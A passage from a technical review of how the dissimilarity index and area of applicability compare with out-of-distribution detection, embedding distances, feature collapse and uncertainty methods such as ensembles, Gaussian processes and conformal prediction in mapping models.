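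Another reply is that some of the failures come from flawed benchmarks. In an appendix, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* compares 11 popular out-of-distribution datasets with cleaned versions, and cleaning lowered the average FPR95 from 22.6% to 12.2%. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a flaw that arises when a supposedly unseen class was in the network's training data. But better benchmarks do not remove the problem, since the Fi-ImageNet-1k benchmark is harder than the datasets the paper examines.

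Yu and colleagues separate two causes of failure. For two of their five material properties, a classifier trained with labels could partly tell foreign from familiar embeddings, with an average AUROC of 0.60 compared with 0.52 for the ordinary scores, so better scores might help. For the other three, even this classifier was no better than guessing, although the materials could differ substantially in chemical composition. The embeddings had lost this difference. Yu and colleagues suggest measuring distance on descriptions of the composition or structure instead, which would be closer to what the DI does.

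### Scoring a method by the errors it avoids

Hendrycks and Gimpel treated the detection of wrong predictions as a separate task from the detection of foreign inputs. Researchers now often call it failure prediction. A score can be good at one task and poor at the other, as Krumpl and colleagues found:

| AUROC for separating | Softmax score | Nearest-neighbour score |
|---|---|---|
| correct from wrong predictions on familiar images | 0.85 | 0.63 |
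| correctly classified familiar images from foreign ones | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| misclassified familiar images from foreign ones | 0.68 | 0.84 |

The softmax score is low for misclassified images, much as it is for out-of-distribution (OOD) ones. This is a weakness in OOD detection but an advantage for a user who wants to avoid errors of any kind. *VOLTA* (2026), a study of how to make networks' confidence match their accuracy, cites earlier work that found the same trade-off in many OOD scores.

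Selective prediction turns this into a practical test. The model may decline to predict, and the evaluation considers how many predictions remain and how good they are. If $u_i$ is a warning score, such as the DI, and $\ell_i$ is the loss for input $i$, a limit $\tau$ gives

$$\text{coverage}(\tau)=\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i:u_i\le\tau\},\qquad \text{risk}(\tau)=\frac{\sum_{i:\,u_i\le\tau}\ell_i}{\#\{i:u_i\le\tau\}}.$$

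If a score is useful, the risk falls as the coverage shrinks. For the eight held-out points used to illustrate the error curve, the table gives the RMSE of the points that remain after discarding those with the highest DI, and after discarding those with the largest errors. The second is the lowest RMSE possible with any score.

| Points kept | Discarding by DI | Best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 161 | 161 |
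| 6 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 96 | 87 |
| 3 | 71 | 67 |

Discarding points at random would leave the mean squared error unchanged on average, so the DI comes close to the ideal in these invented data. But when Yu and colleagues ran such a test on their materials, the 15 scores fell well short of the ideal, closing between 14% and 37% of the gap between random and ideal rejection.

Bomatter and Gouk used selective prediction to compare their generative test with the softmax score. The task was to judge whether a recording was normal, and half of the mixed data had the wrong sampling rate.

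| Rejection by | Coverage, familiar only | Accuracy, familiar only | Coverage, mixed | Accuracy, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Generative test | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Softmax score | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Both | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

The generative test rejected nearly all the altered recordings, which restored the original accuracy, but it did little for difficult cases that resembled the training data. The softmax score helped with those cases but detected very few of the altered recordings. Using both gave the highest accuracy but rejected more than half of the mixed data.

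### What the AOA would gain

Meyer and Pebesma judged the AOA mainly by whether the error inside it matched the cross-validated error. A useless boundary can pass that test. If a model's error is the same everywhere and cross-validation estimates it correctly, the error in a randomly chosen half of the map will also match. A selective-prediction test would reject that random half, because discarding the rest of the map would not lower the error.

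In their simulation with 50 training points, the AOA would have done well on such a test. The few pixels outside it accounted for roughly half of the total squared error, whereas discarding the same number at random would have barely changed the RMSE.

Selective prediction also allows a fair comparison of measures that have different units and thresholds, such as the DI, the local point density and the spread of an ensemble's predictions. A researcher can discard the same share of pixels using each measure and compare the errors that remain. Hateffard and colleagues could have done this with the soil samples within each new country, instead of correlating country averages.

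Measuring how well the DI chooses which pixels to reject cannot replace the original test of whether the stated error matches the true error. If every error on the map were twice as large, the DI would rank the pixels the same way and close the same share of the gap between random and ideal rejection, but the stated error would be wrong by a factor of two. An evaluation of the AOA therefore has to report both the benefit of leaving places out and how closely the stated error matches the true error.

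The usefulness of a map, unlike that of a set of photographs, also depends on where the missing predictions are. A map that lacks a tenth of its pixels, scattered throughout, is still usable almost everywhere. If the missing tenth is a single region, the map is useless to the people who live there, even though the coverage and the risk may be exactly the same.

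## Measuring distance inside neural networks

The dissimilarity index (DI) requires predictors that mean the same thing at every site, and an importance score for each. Images meet neither requirement. A satellite image of 100 by 100 pixels in ten wavelength bands has 100,000 inputs, and its top left pixel may show a roof in one image and a wheat field in the next. Shuffling that pixel among the images to measure its importance would hardly change the prediction, because the neighbouring pixels contain almost the same information.

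Distances between pixel values are also misleading. If an image has black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, with black as 0 and white as 1, shifting the stripes by one pixel changes every value by 1, the largest change possible. A plain grey image with a value of 0.5 at every pixel has no stripes, but it is only half as far from the original as the shifted image is.

*Area of Applicability for Deep Learning* (Görgen, Heilig and colleagues, 2026), a conference contribution co-authored by Hanna Meyer, calls extending the area of applicability (AOA) to deep networks an open research challenge. Like most such attempts, it measures distance between embeddings instead of raw inputs.

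### The distance in the last layer

Chemists used this approach early on. In *A quantitative uncertainty metric controls error in neural network-driven chemical discovery* (2019), Janet, Duan and colleagues trained a network on 1,901 calculated energies of metal complexes, which are metal atoms surrounded by other molecules. The network used 155 numbers describing each complex to predict the energy difference between two arrangements of its electrons. They tested it on 116 complexes chosen to be unlike the training data. The mean absolute error rose from 1.5 kilocalories per mole on the training data to 8.6 on these complexes.

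Janet and colleagues then kept only the complexes within a certain distance of the training data. When they measured distance using the 155 inputs, they could keep 64 complexes with a mean error below 6, but no distance limit brought the mean error below 5. When they measured distance in the network's last hidden layer, they could keep 76 complexes with a mean error below 6, and the closest 30 or so had a mean error of 3. They attribute the improvement to the way training shapes the embedding, in which inputs that hardly affect the prediction also hardly affect the distance.

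A distance has no units of energy, so they converted it into an expected error. They assumed that the error at distance $d$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance

$$\sigma^2(d)=\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2\,d,$$

and estimated the two constants from about 20 of the test complexes. This formula does the same job as Meyer and Pebesma's error curve. About 77% of the errors were within one standard deviation, compared with 44% for an ensemble of networks and 37% for dropout, which runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off. A normal distribution would have 68%.

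The comparison gives the distance an advantage, because it was the only measure scaled using the test complexes. It correlated no more strongly with the absolute errors than the other two measures did, but it let through fewer very large errors when Janet and colleagues used each measure as a cutoff. For one iron complex, the network's prediction was off by 33, and the ensemble gave a standard deviation of 4 while the distance gave 17. For a manganese complex, the prediction was off by 32, and all three measures gave reassuring values.

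Pitsiorlas, Tsantalidou and colleagues (2024), in *A Latent Space Metric for Enhancing Prediction Confidence in Earth Observation Data*, found a larger difference in how well the two kinds of distance track error. Their network compresses satellite and terrain data into an embedding, a short list of numbers, and predicts from it how many mosquitoes a trap will catch. They trained it on data from 2010 to 2020 and tested it on 2021. The distance between embeddings correlated with the absolute error at 0.36 in northern Italy and 0.46 in the Upper Rhine Valley. For the distance between predictors, the correlations were 0.01 and 0.09.

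The embedding may not account for all of that advantage. Pitsiorlas and colleagues measured the distance to the three nearest training points that the network had predicted well, but they mention no such filter for distances measured in the predictors. In Germany, the 20% of samples closest to the training data had a mean error of 5 mosquitoes, against 274 overall. Errors that small suggest that many of these samples came from traps with few mosquitoes, where even a poor model makes only small errors.

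The approach also depends on how well the network was trained. *A hybrid framework for improving uncertainty quantification in deep learning-based QSAR regression*, which uses embedding distances alongside ordinary distances between molecules, notes that embedding distances are meaningful when the network has extracted the features that matter for the task.

### Feature collapse

An embedding can lose differences that matter. Suppose a network has learned the earlier formula for nematodes, $y=100+20\,T+R$, and its last layer is the single number $20\,T+R$. Training site D, at 15 °C and 800 millimetres of rain, has an embedding of 1,100. So does a desert site at 35 °C and 400 millimetres. With the original weights, the desert site has a DI of 1.5, twice the threshold of 0.75, but the distance between the two embeddings is zero.

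Researchers call this feature collapse. It does no harm if nematodes still follow the formula at 35 °C, but if the heat kills them, the prediction is badly wrong and the distance does not reveal the error. Janet and colleagues count it as an advantage that irrelevant differences drop out, but this is also a risk, because a difference that is irrelevant in the training data can be decisive elsewhere. The overlap of dogs and cats in Li and colleagues' network was an example of feature collapse.

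van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, show that some training methods actively encourage collapse. They studied networks that feed their embeddings into a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. The training objective includes a penalty that rises with the determinant of a matrix of similarities between training points. For two points with similarity $s$, the determinant is

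$$\begin{vmatrix}1&s\\ s&1\end{vmatrix}=1-s^2,$$

which falls to zero as the two embeddings move together and $s$ approaches 1. (The full penalty also contains a noise term, which keeps it finite.) The network can therefore improve its score by squeezing embeddings together. In a two-dimensional example, an unconstrained network flattened the whole plane into a line, and a point from an empty region landed on top of the training data.

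Their remedy is to limit how much the network may shrink or stretch distances. For any two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, the embedding $f$ should satisfy

$$K_L\,d(x_1,x_2)\;\le\; d\big(f(x_1),f(x_2)\big)\;\le\; K_U\,d(x_1,x_2),$$

with $K_L$ above zero. The lower limit rules out collapse, and the upper one stops small changes in the input from causing large jumps. The network with the embedding $20\,T+R$ breaks the lower limit, because it puts two different sites at a distance of zero.

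Several methods impose the limits, at least approximately. Van Amersfoort and colleagues add each layer's input to its output, which helps preserve information about the input, and cap how far each layer can stretch distances. A penalty during training is easier to program, but the results are sensitive to its strength. Networks with reversible layers can guarantee both limits but need much more memory.

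With small photographs as the familiar data and house numbers as the foreign data, one such model had an AUROC of 0.498 without the constraint, no better than guessing, and 0.959 with it. A second model improved from 0.876 to 0.958. The constraint did not reduce accuracy, but the constrained and unconstrained versions also used different network designs, so it may not explain the whole improvement.

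This remedy ties the embedding to distances between raw inputs, but modellers turned to embeddings because those distances mean so little for images. Preserving them exactly would bring back the problem with the stripes. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) therefore refers to preserving distance moderately. It also argues that foreign inputs cannot be detected, even in principle, once their embeddings overlap with those of familiar inputs. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) suggests that collapse may be why embedding distances had not measured uncertainty as well as ensembles.

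### Satellite images from ten countries

Görgen and colleagues tested whether embedding distances can mark out an AOA. They used 480,038 satellite images from ten European countries, with a land-cover class for every pixel, and trained networks for three tasks: listing the land-cover classes in an image, predicting several numbers per image, and classifying every pixel. They compared 48 ways of measuring the distance, which combined

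- Euclidean distance or cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two embeddings
- the full embedding or its main directions of variation, keeping 95%, 85% or 75% of the variance
- six numbers of neighbours, from 1 to 200.

They judged each version by whether the error of accepted images stayed close to the model's estimated error and whether the error of rejected images was clearly higher. The table, calculated from their reported coefficients, shows how far the error rose above the estimate with one neighbour and the full embedding.

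| Task | Accepted, Euclidean | Rejected, Euclidean | Accepted, cosine | Rejected, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes in an image | 9% | 31% | 9% | 58% |
| Several numbers per image | 9% | 54% | 10% | 46% |
| Class of every pixel | 10% | 28% | 7% | 42% |

The distances separated better predictions from worse ones in all three tasks. The error on accepted images was about 9% above the estimate almost regardless of the settings, so the estimate was approximately correct inside the boundary.

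No setting was best for all three tasks. Cosine distance widened the gap between accepted and rejected images in the two classification tasks but narrowed it when the network predicted numbers. Reducing the embedding while keeping 75% of its variance had the same mixed effect. Using 200 neighbours instead of one narrowed the gap by 7 percentage points when the network predicted the classes in an image and by 3 when it predicted the classes of pixels, but made no difference when it predicted numbers. Cosine distance may have narrowed the gap for numbers because it ignores the length of an embedding, which could help a network represent how large a number is.

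The results come from one collection of images. The 48 versions also reuse the same images from the same ten countries, so Görgen and colleagues' very small p-values probably overstate how certain the differences between settings are.

### Plant traits, clouds and water

Cherif, Kattenborn and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Assessment in Deep Learning-based Plant Trait Retrievals from Hyperspectral data*, measured distance both between inputs and between embeddings. Their network predicts six plant traits, such as chlorophyll and nitrogen content, from reflected light in 1,522 narrow wavelength bands. They held out each of their 50 datasets in turn. For every held-out sample, they calculated the median cosine distance to its 50 nearest training samples, once for the reflected light and once for the embedding, and divided it by the training mean, as in the DI.

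They then fitted a model that predicts from the two distances how large the error could be. It estimates the level that 95% of absolute errors should stay below, by minimising the loss

$$\rho(u)=\begin{cases}0.95\,u & u\ge 0\\ 0.05\,|u| & u<0\end{cases}$$

where $u$ is the actual absolute error minus the predicted limit. An error that exceeds the limit costs 19 times as much as one that falls short of it by the same amount, so the total is lowest when about 5% of the errors exceed the limit. Meyer and Pebesma's curve gives a typical error at each distance, whereas this one gives a near-worst case.

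To compare the method with ensembles and dropout, they applied the network to a satellite image of Leipzig and an aerial image of a lake in the United States. Clouds and water have no chlorophyll content to measure, so there were no true errors. Cherif and colleagues instead checked whether the estimated uncertainty differed between vegetation and everything else, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance

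$$D=\max_u\left|F_{\text{vegetation}}(u)-F_{\text{other}}(u)\right|,$$

where $F(u)$ is the share of pixels with an uncertainty of at most $u$. It is 0 if the two groups have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap. The table gives the average over the six traits.

| Method | Satellite, 30 m pixels | Aircraft, 1 m pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Distances | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Ensemble that also predicts its own error | 0.48 | 0.47 |
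| Ordinary ensemble | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Dropout | 0.21 | 0.33 |

The distances separated the two groups best in both images. But $D$ does not depend on which group has the higher uncertainty, and the order was wrong for one trait, leaf area index (the area of leaves above a square metre of ground). Its estimated uncertainty in the satellite image was lower for water, shadow and clouds than for vegetation, but the trait still counts as a success in the average of 0.65.

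The reversal occurs because extra leaves hardly change the light that a dense canopy reflects, so dense canopies all look alike and are close to the training data. The network also underestimates their leaf area the most. Its largest errors therefore occur at short distances, and the fitted limit falls as distance increases. Meyer and Pebesma's curve cannot fall, so it would not have reproduced this pattern in the training data, but it would have avoided low uncertainties for clouds.

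Built-up areas in the satellite image had lower uncertainties than water, because a 30-metre pixel often contains trees and grass as well as buildings. This is reasonable for a distance that measures how much a pixel looks like vegetation, but the trait values for such pixels may still be inaccurate.

Cherif and colleagues could check the errors on vegetation, but those results are harder to interpret. They grouped held-out samples by estimated uncertainty and calculated the gap between each group's RMSE and its uncertainty, as a share of the uncertainty. The average gap was 0.44 to 0.53 for the distances, depending on the trait, and 0.12 to 0.65 for the ordinary ensemble, which they had also scaled up to cover 95% of errors. They treat a smaller gap as better, but for normally distributed errors a correct 95% limit is 1.96 times the RMSE, which gives a gap of 0.96/1.96, or 0.49. By that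 standard the distances did well on every trait, and a gap of 0.12 would mean that the ensemble's limits were too narrow.

The distance between inputs contributed much more to the estimates than the distance between embeddings, with coefficients of 53.7 and 7.1 for leaf mass per area. Cherif and colleagues suggest that the embedding drops features of the light that don't help predict traits but do reveal an unfamiliar scene. The result is the opposite of what Pitsiorlas and colleagues found for mosquitoes, but the inputs differ in kind. A spectrum is an ordered curve in which each band has a fixed meaning, so distances between spectra are more meaningful than distances between photographs or between mixtures of rainfall, slope and temperature. The two distances are also probably correlated, in which case the coefficients don't show how well each would do alone.

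### Sparse codes and a random control

Many mapmakers now use ready-made embeddings, which describe every ten-metre pixel of the Earth's land surface with a list of numbers. AlphaEarth uses 64 numbers per pixel and Tessera uses 128. Each number usually mixes several unrelated things, such as water and trees, so two unlike pixels can be close together in the embedding space.

In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each embedding as a list of 1,024 numbers, only about 16 of them nonzero, and then reconstructs the embedding from that list. Ideally, each entry would stand for one recognisable thing instead of a mixture. They measure the distance to the five nearest training pixels in this sparse code, weighting each entry by its coefficient in a linear model of the response.

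They tested the distance on maps of canopy height and elevation. In each of 88 tests per map, they held out 1,000 sites and trained a linear model on 12,000 others, leaving a gap of up to 4,000 kilometres or a comparable difference in climate between the two sets. They then calculated the rank correlation between distance and absolute error. The table shows the number of tests in which the sparse code did better than the original embedding, and the median gain in correlation.

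| Response and code | AlphaEarth | Tessera |
|---|---|---|
| Canopy height, trained code | 77 of 88, +0.17 | 75 of 88, +0.21 |
| Canopy height, random code | 75 of 88, +0.19 | 57 of 88, +0.07 |
| Elevation, trained code | 41 of 88, 0.00 | 49 of 88, +0.02 |

The random code, used as a control, compares each embedding with 1,024 randomly chosen directions and keeps only the best matches, so it is as sparse as the trained code but untrained. On AlphaEarth, it improved the ranking as much as the trained code did. The improvement there cannot be due to entries that stand for recognisable things, because a random code has none. In both codes, most entries are zero and a linear model supplies the weights. On Tessera, the random code achieved about a third of the trained code's gain, so training helped there.

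Without the random embedding as a control, the canopy results would have looked like good evidence that interpretable features give better warnings. Any study that reports a gain from a new embedding without trying a random one is open to the same mistake.

Benson and colleagues suggest that canopy height benefits because it depends on the type of vegetation, which a few entries can indicate, while elevation varies within every type. In their account, the distance is large when a pixel activates entries that were never active in the training region. With their weights, this can't be quite right, because an entry that is zero at every training site gets a coefficient of zero and drops out of the distance. The distance could still grow if entries that are active at the training sites are inactive in the new pixel.

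Using both distances to rank the errors of a single model was a second precaution that changed the result. In an earlier set of tests, they had scored each distance against the errors of a model trained on the same representation, and the sparse code seemed to help with elevation too, in 70 of 104 cases. But the model trained on the sparse code predicted elevation less well, and its larger errors were easier to rank. The gain disappeared when both distances ranked the same model's errors. The 88 tests are not fully independent, because they come from only 16 locations with gaps of different widths.

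### A simpler warning that did better

*Below-ground Fungal Biodiversity Can be Monitored Using Self-Supervised Learning Satellite Features* (Young et al.) predicts the number of fungal species in soil from Tessera embeddings and compares several warnings that require no measurements at the new site. Each warning flags a tenth of the samples. If a warning were no better than chance, those samples would account for a tenth of the total absolute error.

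| Samples flagged | Share of error, relative to chance |
|---|---|
| Highest predicted number of species | 1.94 |
| Fewest other samples within a kilometre | 1.67 |
| Most novel embedding | 1.65 |
| Farthest from the nearest training sample | 1.60 |
| Largest actual errors (best possible) | 3.97 |

Flagging samples with novel embeddings closes only about 22% of the gap between chance and the best possible warning, while simply flagging the highest predictions closes 32%. Errors are larger where there are more species to count. In a related analysis, the mean absolute error rose from 7 in the quarter of samples with the lowest predictions to 72 in the quarter with the highest. Studies of embedding distance rarely report this comparison, although it is easy to make and would be especially informative for the mosquitoes.

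Measuring distance may also do little to reveal the study's largest failure. Models trained on European samples and tested on Asian ones had an R² of −9.8, mainly because they predicted similar numbers of species for both regions, when European soils have many more. Young and colleagues attribute the failure to regional differences in host trees and in the barriers that keep species apart. If they are right, this is concept shift, which no distance between inputs can detect.

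### Choices without a rule

Meyer and Pebesma prescribe the space, the weights and the number of neighbours for the original DI, but each group using embeddings has made its own choices.

| Study | Where it measures distance | Distance | Neighbours | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janet and colleagues | last hidden layer | Euclidean | 1 to 10 | none |
| Pitsiorlas and colleagues | compressed inputs | Euclidean | 3, all well predicted | none |
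| Görgen and colleagues | embedding, full or reduced | Euclidean or cosine | 1 to 200 | none |
| Cherif and colleagues | inputs and final convolutional layers | cosine | 50 | none |
| Benson and colleagues | sparse code of a ready-made embedding | Euclidean | 5 | linear coefficients |

Distances measured in late layers mainly reflect what the prediction depends on, but the risk of collapse is higher there. Early layers keep more of the input, including more differences that don't matter to the prediction. None of these studies systematically compares the layers of one network.

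The choice of weights can change the result as much as the choice of embedding. In a broader set of 208 comparisons, the sparse code ranked errors better than the original embedding in 165 cases when the weights were linear coefficients, but in only 129 when they were random forest importance scores, which are closer to Meyer and Pebesma's method.

The evidence on how many neighbours to use is also mixed. Janet and colleagues found that their embedding distance was not very sensitive to the number of neighbours. Cherif and colleagues chose 50 so that single odd training samples would not dominate. But in two of the three tasks of Görgen and colleagues, one neighbour separated good from bad predictions better than 50 did.

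For now, a modeller has to settle these questions by holding out whole regions and checking which version best ranks the errors there. The final test then needs other regions, because the winning version will look better than it is on the data used to select it. Even a good ranking does not determine where the area of applicability ends. When Benson and colleagues held out Europe, the whisker rule excluded 7.5% of the continent's pixels using the original AlphaEarth embedding and 11.2% using a sparse code. The two versions disagreed about 11.5% of the pixels, and the team proposes checking those pixels first in the field.

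## How the measure relates to uncertainty estimates

Many maps include a layer that shows how uncertain each prediction is, often as a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability such as 90%. The methods most common in mapping produce intervals that don't always widen where training data are missing, so the dissimilarity index (DI) can add information. The DI would add little to the intervals from methods that do widen them wherever data are missing.

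### Noise and missing data

Two sites with the same temperature, rainfall and soil can still have different numbers of nematodes. For a model with only those predictors, this variation is noise, and more samples from the same conditions will not remove it. Statisticians call the resulting uncertainty aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the relationship between predictors and response well enough, and more data can reduce it.

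Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, separate the two with a standard formula. If $\theta$ stands for any one of the models that the training data $\mathcal D$ leave plausible, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x,\mathcal D)=\underbrace{\mathbb E_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x,\theta)\big]}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb E[y\mid x,\theta]\big)}_{\text{disagreement between models}}.$$

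Suppose three equally plausible models predict 900, 1,000 and 1,100 nematodes at a new site, each with a noise standard deviation of 200. The noise contributes 40,000 to the variance and the disagreement between the models contributes about 6,700, so the total standard deviation is about 216. Better data could bring the predictions closer together, but the total standard deviation would stay at 200 or above.

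Which variation counts as noise depends on the predictors. If soil pH affects nematodes but the modeller leaves it out, its effect counts as noise, whereas a model that includes pH could learn that effect.

The dissimilarity index (DI) addresses only the part of epistemic uncertainty that comes from a lack of similar training data. Meyer and Pebesma call this part reducible because new samples from the unfamiliar conditions would shrink it. A site that exactly matches a training site has a DI of 0, however noisy the response is. The area of applicability accounts for noise only through the cross-validated error that is supposed to hold inside it.

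### Spread among trees and quantile forests

With a random forest, the cheapest uncertainty estimate is the standard deviation of the individual trees' predictions. A quantile regression forest goes further and estimates the whole distribution of the response. It uses the weights $w_i(x)$ with which an ordinary forest averages the training responses $Y_i$, but adds up the weights of all responses below a given value:

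$$\hat F(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x)\,\mathbf 1\{Y_i\le y\}.$$

A 90% interval runs from the value where this sum reaches 0.05 to the value where it reaches 0.95. The interval is wide if the training sites that share a new site's final groups have very different responses.

The new site's predictors affect the interval only through the weights, which stop changing past the forest's last threshold. A site with 1,200 millimetres of rain therefore has the same interval, and the same spread among the trees, as an otherwise identical site with 5,000 millimetres. The interval also cannot extend beyond the range of the training responses. If nematodes keep increasing with rainfall, the wet site in the four-site example has 1,600, but the highest count in the training data is 1,200. No interval from a quantile regression forest can contain the true value there, whatever its stated probability.

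The spread of the trees' predictions can still reveal an unusual combination of predictors. Suppose cool, wet sites have 1,000 nematodes and hot, dry ones have 200, and half the trees separate the two groups by temperature and half by rainfall. At a hot, wet site, half the trees predict 200 and half predict 1,000, so the standard deviation is 400. At a dry site hotter than any in the training data, every tree predicts 200 and the standard deviation is zero.

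In their simulation of Europe with 50 training points, Meyer and Pebesma mapped the standard deviation of the 500 trees' predictions and found that its pattern was very different from that of the true errors. The DI matched the errors much better, with a correlation of 0.71. Their preprint gives no correlation for the standard deviation, so that part of the comparison is only visual.

The interval of a linear regression does widen. For a new point $x$ it is

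$$\hat y(x)\pm t\,s\,\sqrt{1+h(x)},$$

where $s$ is the estimated standard deviation of the noise, $t$ is about 2 for a 95% interval, and $h$ is the leverage, which grows with the Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the training data. The 1 under the root represents the noise and $h$ the uncertainty about the line. With one predictor, 50 training points and $s=100$, the interval extends 203 to either side at the centre, 221 at three standard deviations from it and 352 at ten.

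This widening is of limited use. The formula assumes that the straight line continues, so the interval can be far too narrow if the relationship bends. Because leverage measures distance from the centre, the interval is also narrowest in the empty middle of the ring-shaped data set.

### Deep ensembles and dropout

A deep ensemble consists of several neural networks with the same design and training data but different random starting values. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the networks' predictions, and their disagreement estimates the epistemic uncertainty. If each network also predicts the size of the noise, the formula above gives the total uncertainty. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026), a guide to making maps from satellite data, describes a global map of canopy height made this way with ten networks, each of which had to be run for the whole globe.

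Networks trained on the same data tend to learn the same mistakes, so, according to the guide, they agree in the regions where all of them are wrong. For example, five networks might predict 490, 495, 500, 505 and 510 nematodes at a place that has 900. The standard deviation of their predictions is about 7, but their mean is off by 400. The classifiers that agreed on the wrong answer for the drug pemirolast failed in the same way.

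Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation than an ensemble because it uses the spread among repeated runs of a single network. According to the guide, dropout systematically underestimates uncertainty because the altered networks are all close variants of one solution. A repulsive ensemble adds a penalty during training that pushes its members towards different predictions. The members vary more as a result, but their variety need not increase with distance from the training data. In the plant-trait comparison, distances separated vegetation from clouds and water better than ensembles or dropout did.

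Even the division of uncertainty into noise and missing knowledge can be wrong. Haußmann and colleagues trained classifiers on points forming two interlocking half-moons, after removing all the points in a central square. One classifier was a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. With a common approximation, it attributed its uncertainty inside the empty square to noise, although the cause was the lack of samples there. A user who trusted that result would wrongly conclude that collecting more samples in the square would not help.

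### Kriging and Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is the method whose uncertainty most resembles the DI. The modeller chooses a covariance function, or kernel, $k(a,b)$, which states how closely the response at point $a$ should follow the response at point $b$. A common choice is

$$k(a,b)=s^2\exp\!\left(-\frac{d(a,b)^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the response before any data, $d$ is the distance, and the length scale $\ell$ determines how quickly the similarity fades. Let $K$ be the table of covariances between all pairs of training points, $k_*$ the list of covariances between the training points and a new point $x_*$, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. The epistemic variance at the new point is

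$$\sigma_*^2=k(x_*,x_*)-k_*^{T}\,(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,k_*.$$

The first term is the variance without any data, and the second is the amount that the training points explain. Far from all of them, the entries of $k_*$ approach zero and the variance returns to $s^2$. With a single training point at distance $d$ and no noise, the formula reduces to

$$\sigma_*^2=s^2\left(1-e^{-d^2/\ell^2}\right).$$

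This variance always rises with distance, so it ranks new points exactly as the DI does, but it levels off at $s^2$, while the DI has no upper limit. The training responses affect the variance only through the fitted values of $s$, $\ell$ and $\sigma$, much as they affect the DI only through the importance weights.

With several training points, their number and arrangement matter too. The table applies the formula to the four-site example, using the same weighted distances as the DI, $s=400$ and no noise. The last three columns give the standard deviation $\sigma_*$ for three length scales.

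| New site | DI | Local point density | $\ell=1$ | $\ell=3$ | $\ell=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as training site D | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Centre of the training data | 0.625 | 4 | 398 | 138 | 13 |
| Hot site | 0.75 | 1 | 400 | 296 | 48 |
| Wet site | 1.00 | 0 | 400 | 359 | 80 |

At a length scale of 3, the prediction for the hot site is more than twice as uncertain as the prediction for the centre, although the two sites have similar DIs. The centre lies between four training sites and the hot site lies beyond them, but the DI does not account for this difference.

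The formula also accounts for noise in the neighbours. If the noise has a standard deviation of 200 and $s$ is 400, one training site with the same conditions as the new site leaves a standard deviation of 179, and eight such sites leave 70. The DI is 0 in both cases.

These advantages depend on the kernel. The standard deviation at the hot site is 400 or 48 depending on the length scale, which is estimated from data collected under the sampled conditions. If nematodes respond smoothly to temperature between 5 and 15 °C but collapse at 25 °C, the fitted length scale will be too long for the hot site and the interval too narrow. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* raises the same problem for large maps, because tropical forests and savannas vary in different ways and a single kernel cannot describe both.

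A Gaussian process can, on the other hand, provide what the DI's weights lack, which is a statistical justification. If every predictor has its own length scale $\ell_j$, the kernel depends on

$$\sum_j\left(\frac{x_{aj}-x_{bj}}{\ell_j}\right)^2,$$

so $1/\ell_j$ takes the place of the importance weight. The modeller can choose the length scales that make the observed responses most probable, instead of borrowing a score from a different calculation.

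Kriging is the name for the same method in geostatistics, where distance is usually measured on the ground, so its variance depends on how far away the samples are and not on how similar their conditions are. Kriging with external drift adds predictors through a regression. Fouedjio and Klump (2019), in *Exploring prediction uncertainty of spatial data in geostatistical and machine learning approaches*, compared it with quantile regression forests on simulated and real data. Kriging did better where the response depended linearly on the predictors, and the forest did better where the relationship was nonlinear and neighbouring places were only weakly correlated. Where the relationship was nonlinear and spatial correlation was strong, the forest predicted more accurately, but its uncertainty estimates were no more accurate.

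Computing time is a practical obstacle because it grows with the cube of the number of training points, so doubling the data makes the calculation take eight times as long. Approximations summarise the data with a smaller set of representative points, but according to the guide, these may poorly cover sparsely sampled conditions, where the uncertainty matters most.

Some neural networks end in a Gaussian process that takes the embedding as input. Koller, Jung and Zhu (2024), in *Can Land Cover Classification Models Benefit From Distance-Aware Architectures?*, trained such networks on satellite images of either built-up or natural land and tested whether their uncertainty could be used to detect images of the other kind. The networks performed about as well as other uncertainty methods, and up to 2% better in some experiments. On one of the two datasets, constraining the network's weights,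 which is meant to prevent feature collapse, seemed to make detection worse.

Koller and colleagues define a model as distance-aware if its uncertainty rises with the average distance to the training data. Taken literally, this definition can require lower uncertainty in a gap in the data than at the training points themselves. If the training points lie on a ring of radius 1, for example, their average distance is 1 from the empty centre but about 1.27 from each other. Using the nearest-neighbour distance avoids this problem.

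### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction makes no assumption about the shape of the relationship or the noise. The split version, which Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, describe along with their extension of it, works as follows:

1. Divide the data into a training part and a calibration part of $n$ points.
2. Train any model on the training part.
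3. Calculate the absolute error $s_i=|y_i-\hat y_i|$ at each calibration point.
4. For intervals with a probability of $1-\alpha$, let $q$ be the error with rank $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$, counting from the smallest.
5. The interval at a new point is $\hat y(x)\pm q$.

With 99 calibration points and a target of 90%, $q$ is the 90th smallest error. If the new point comes from the same source as the calibration points, its error is equally likely to have any rank among all 100. The chance that it is one of the 90 smallest is 90%, so

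$$P\big(|y-\hat y(x)|\le q\big)\ge 1-\alpha.$$

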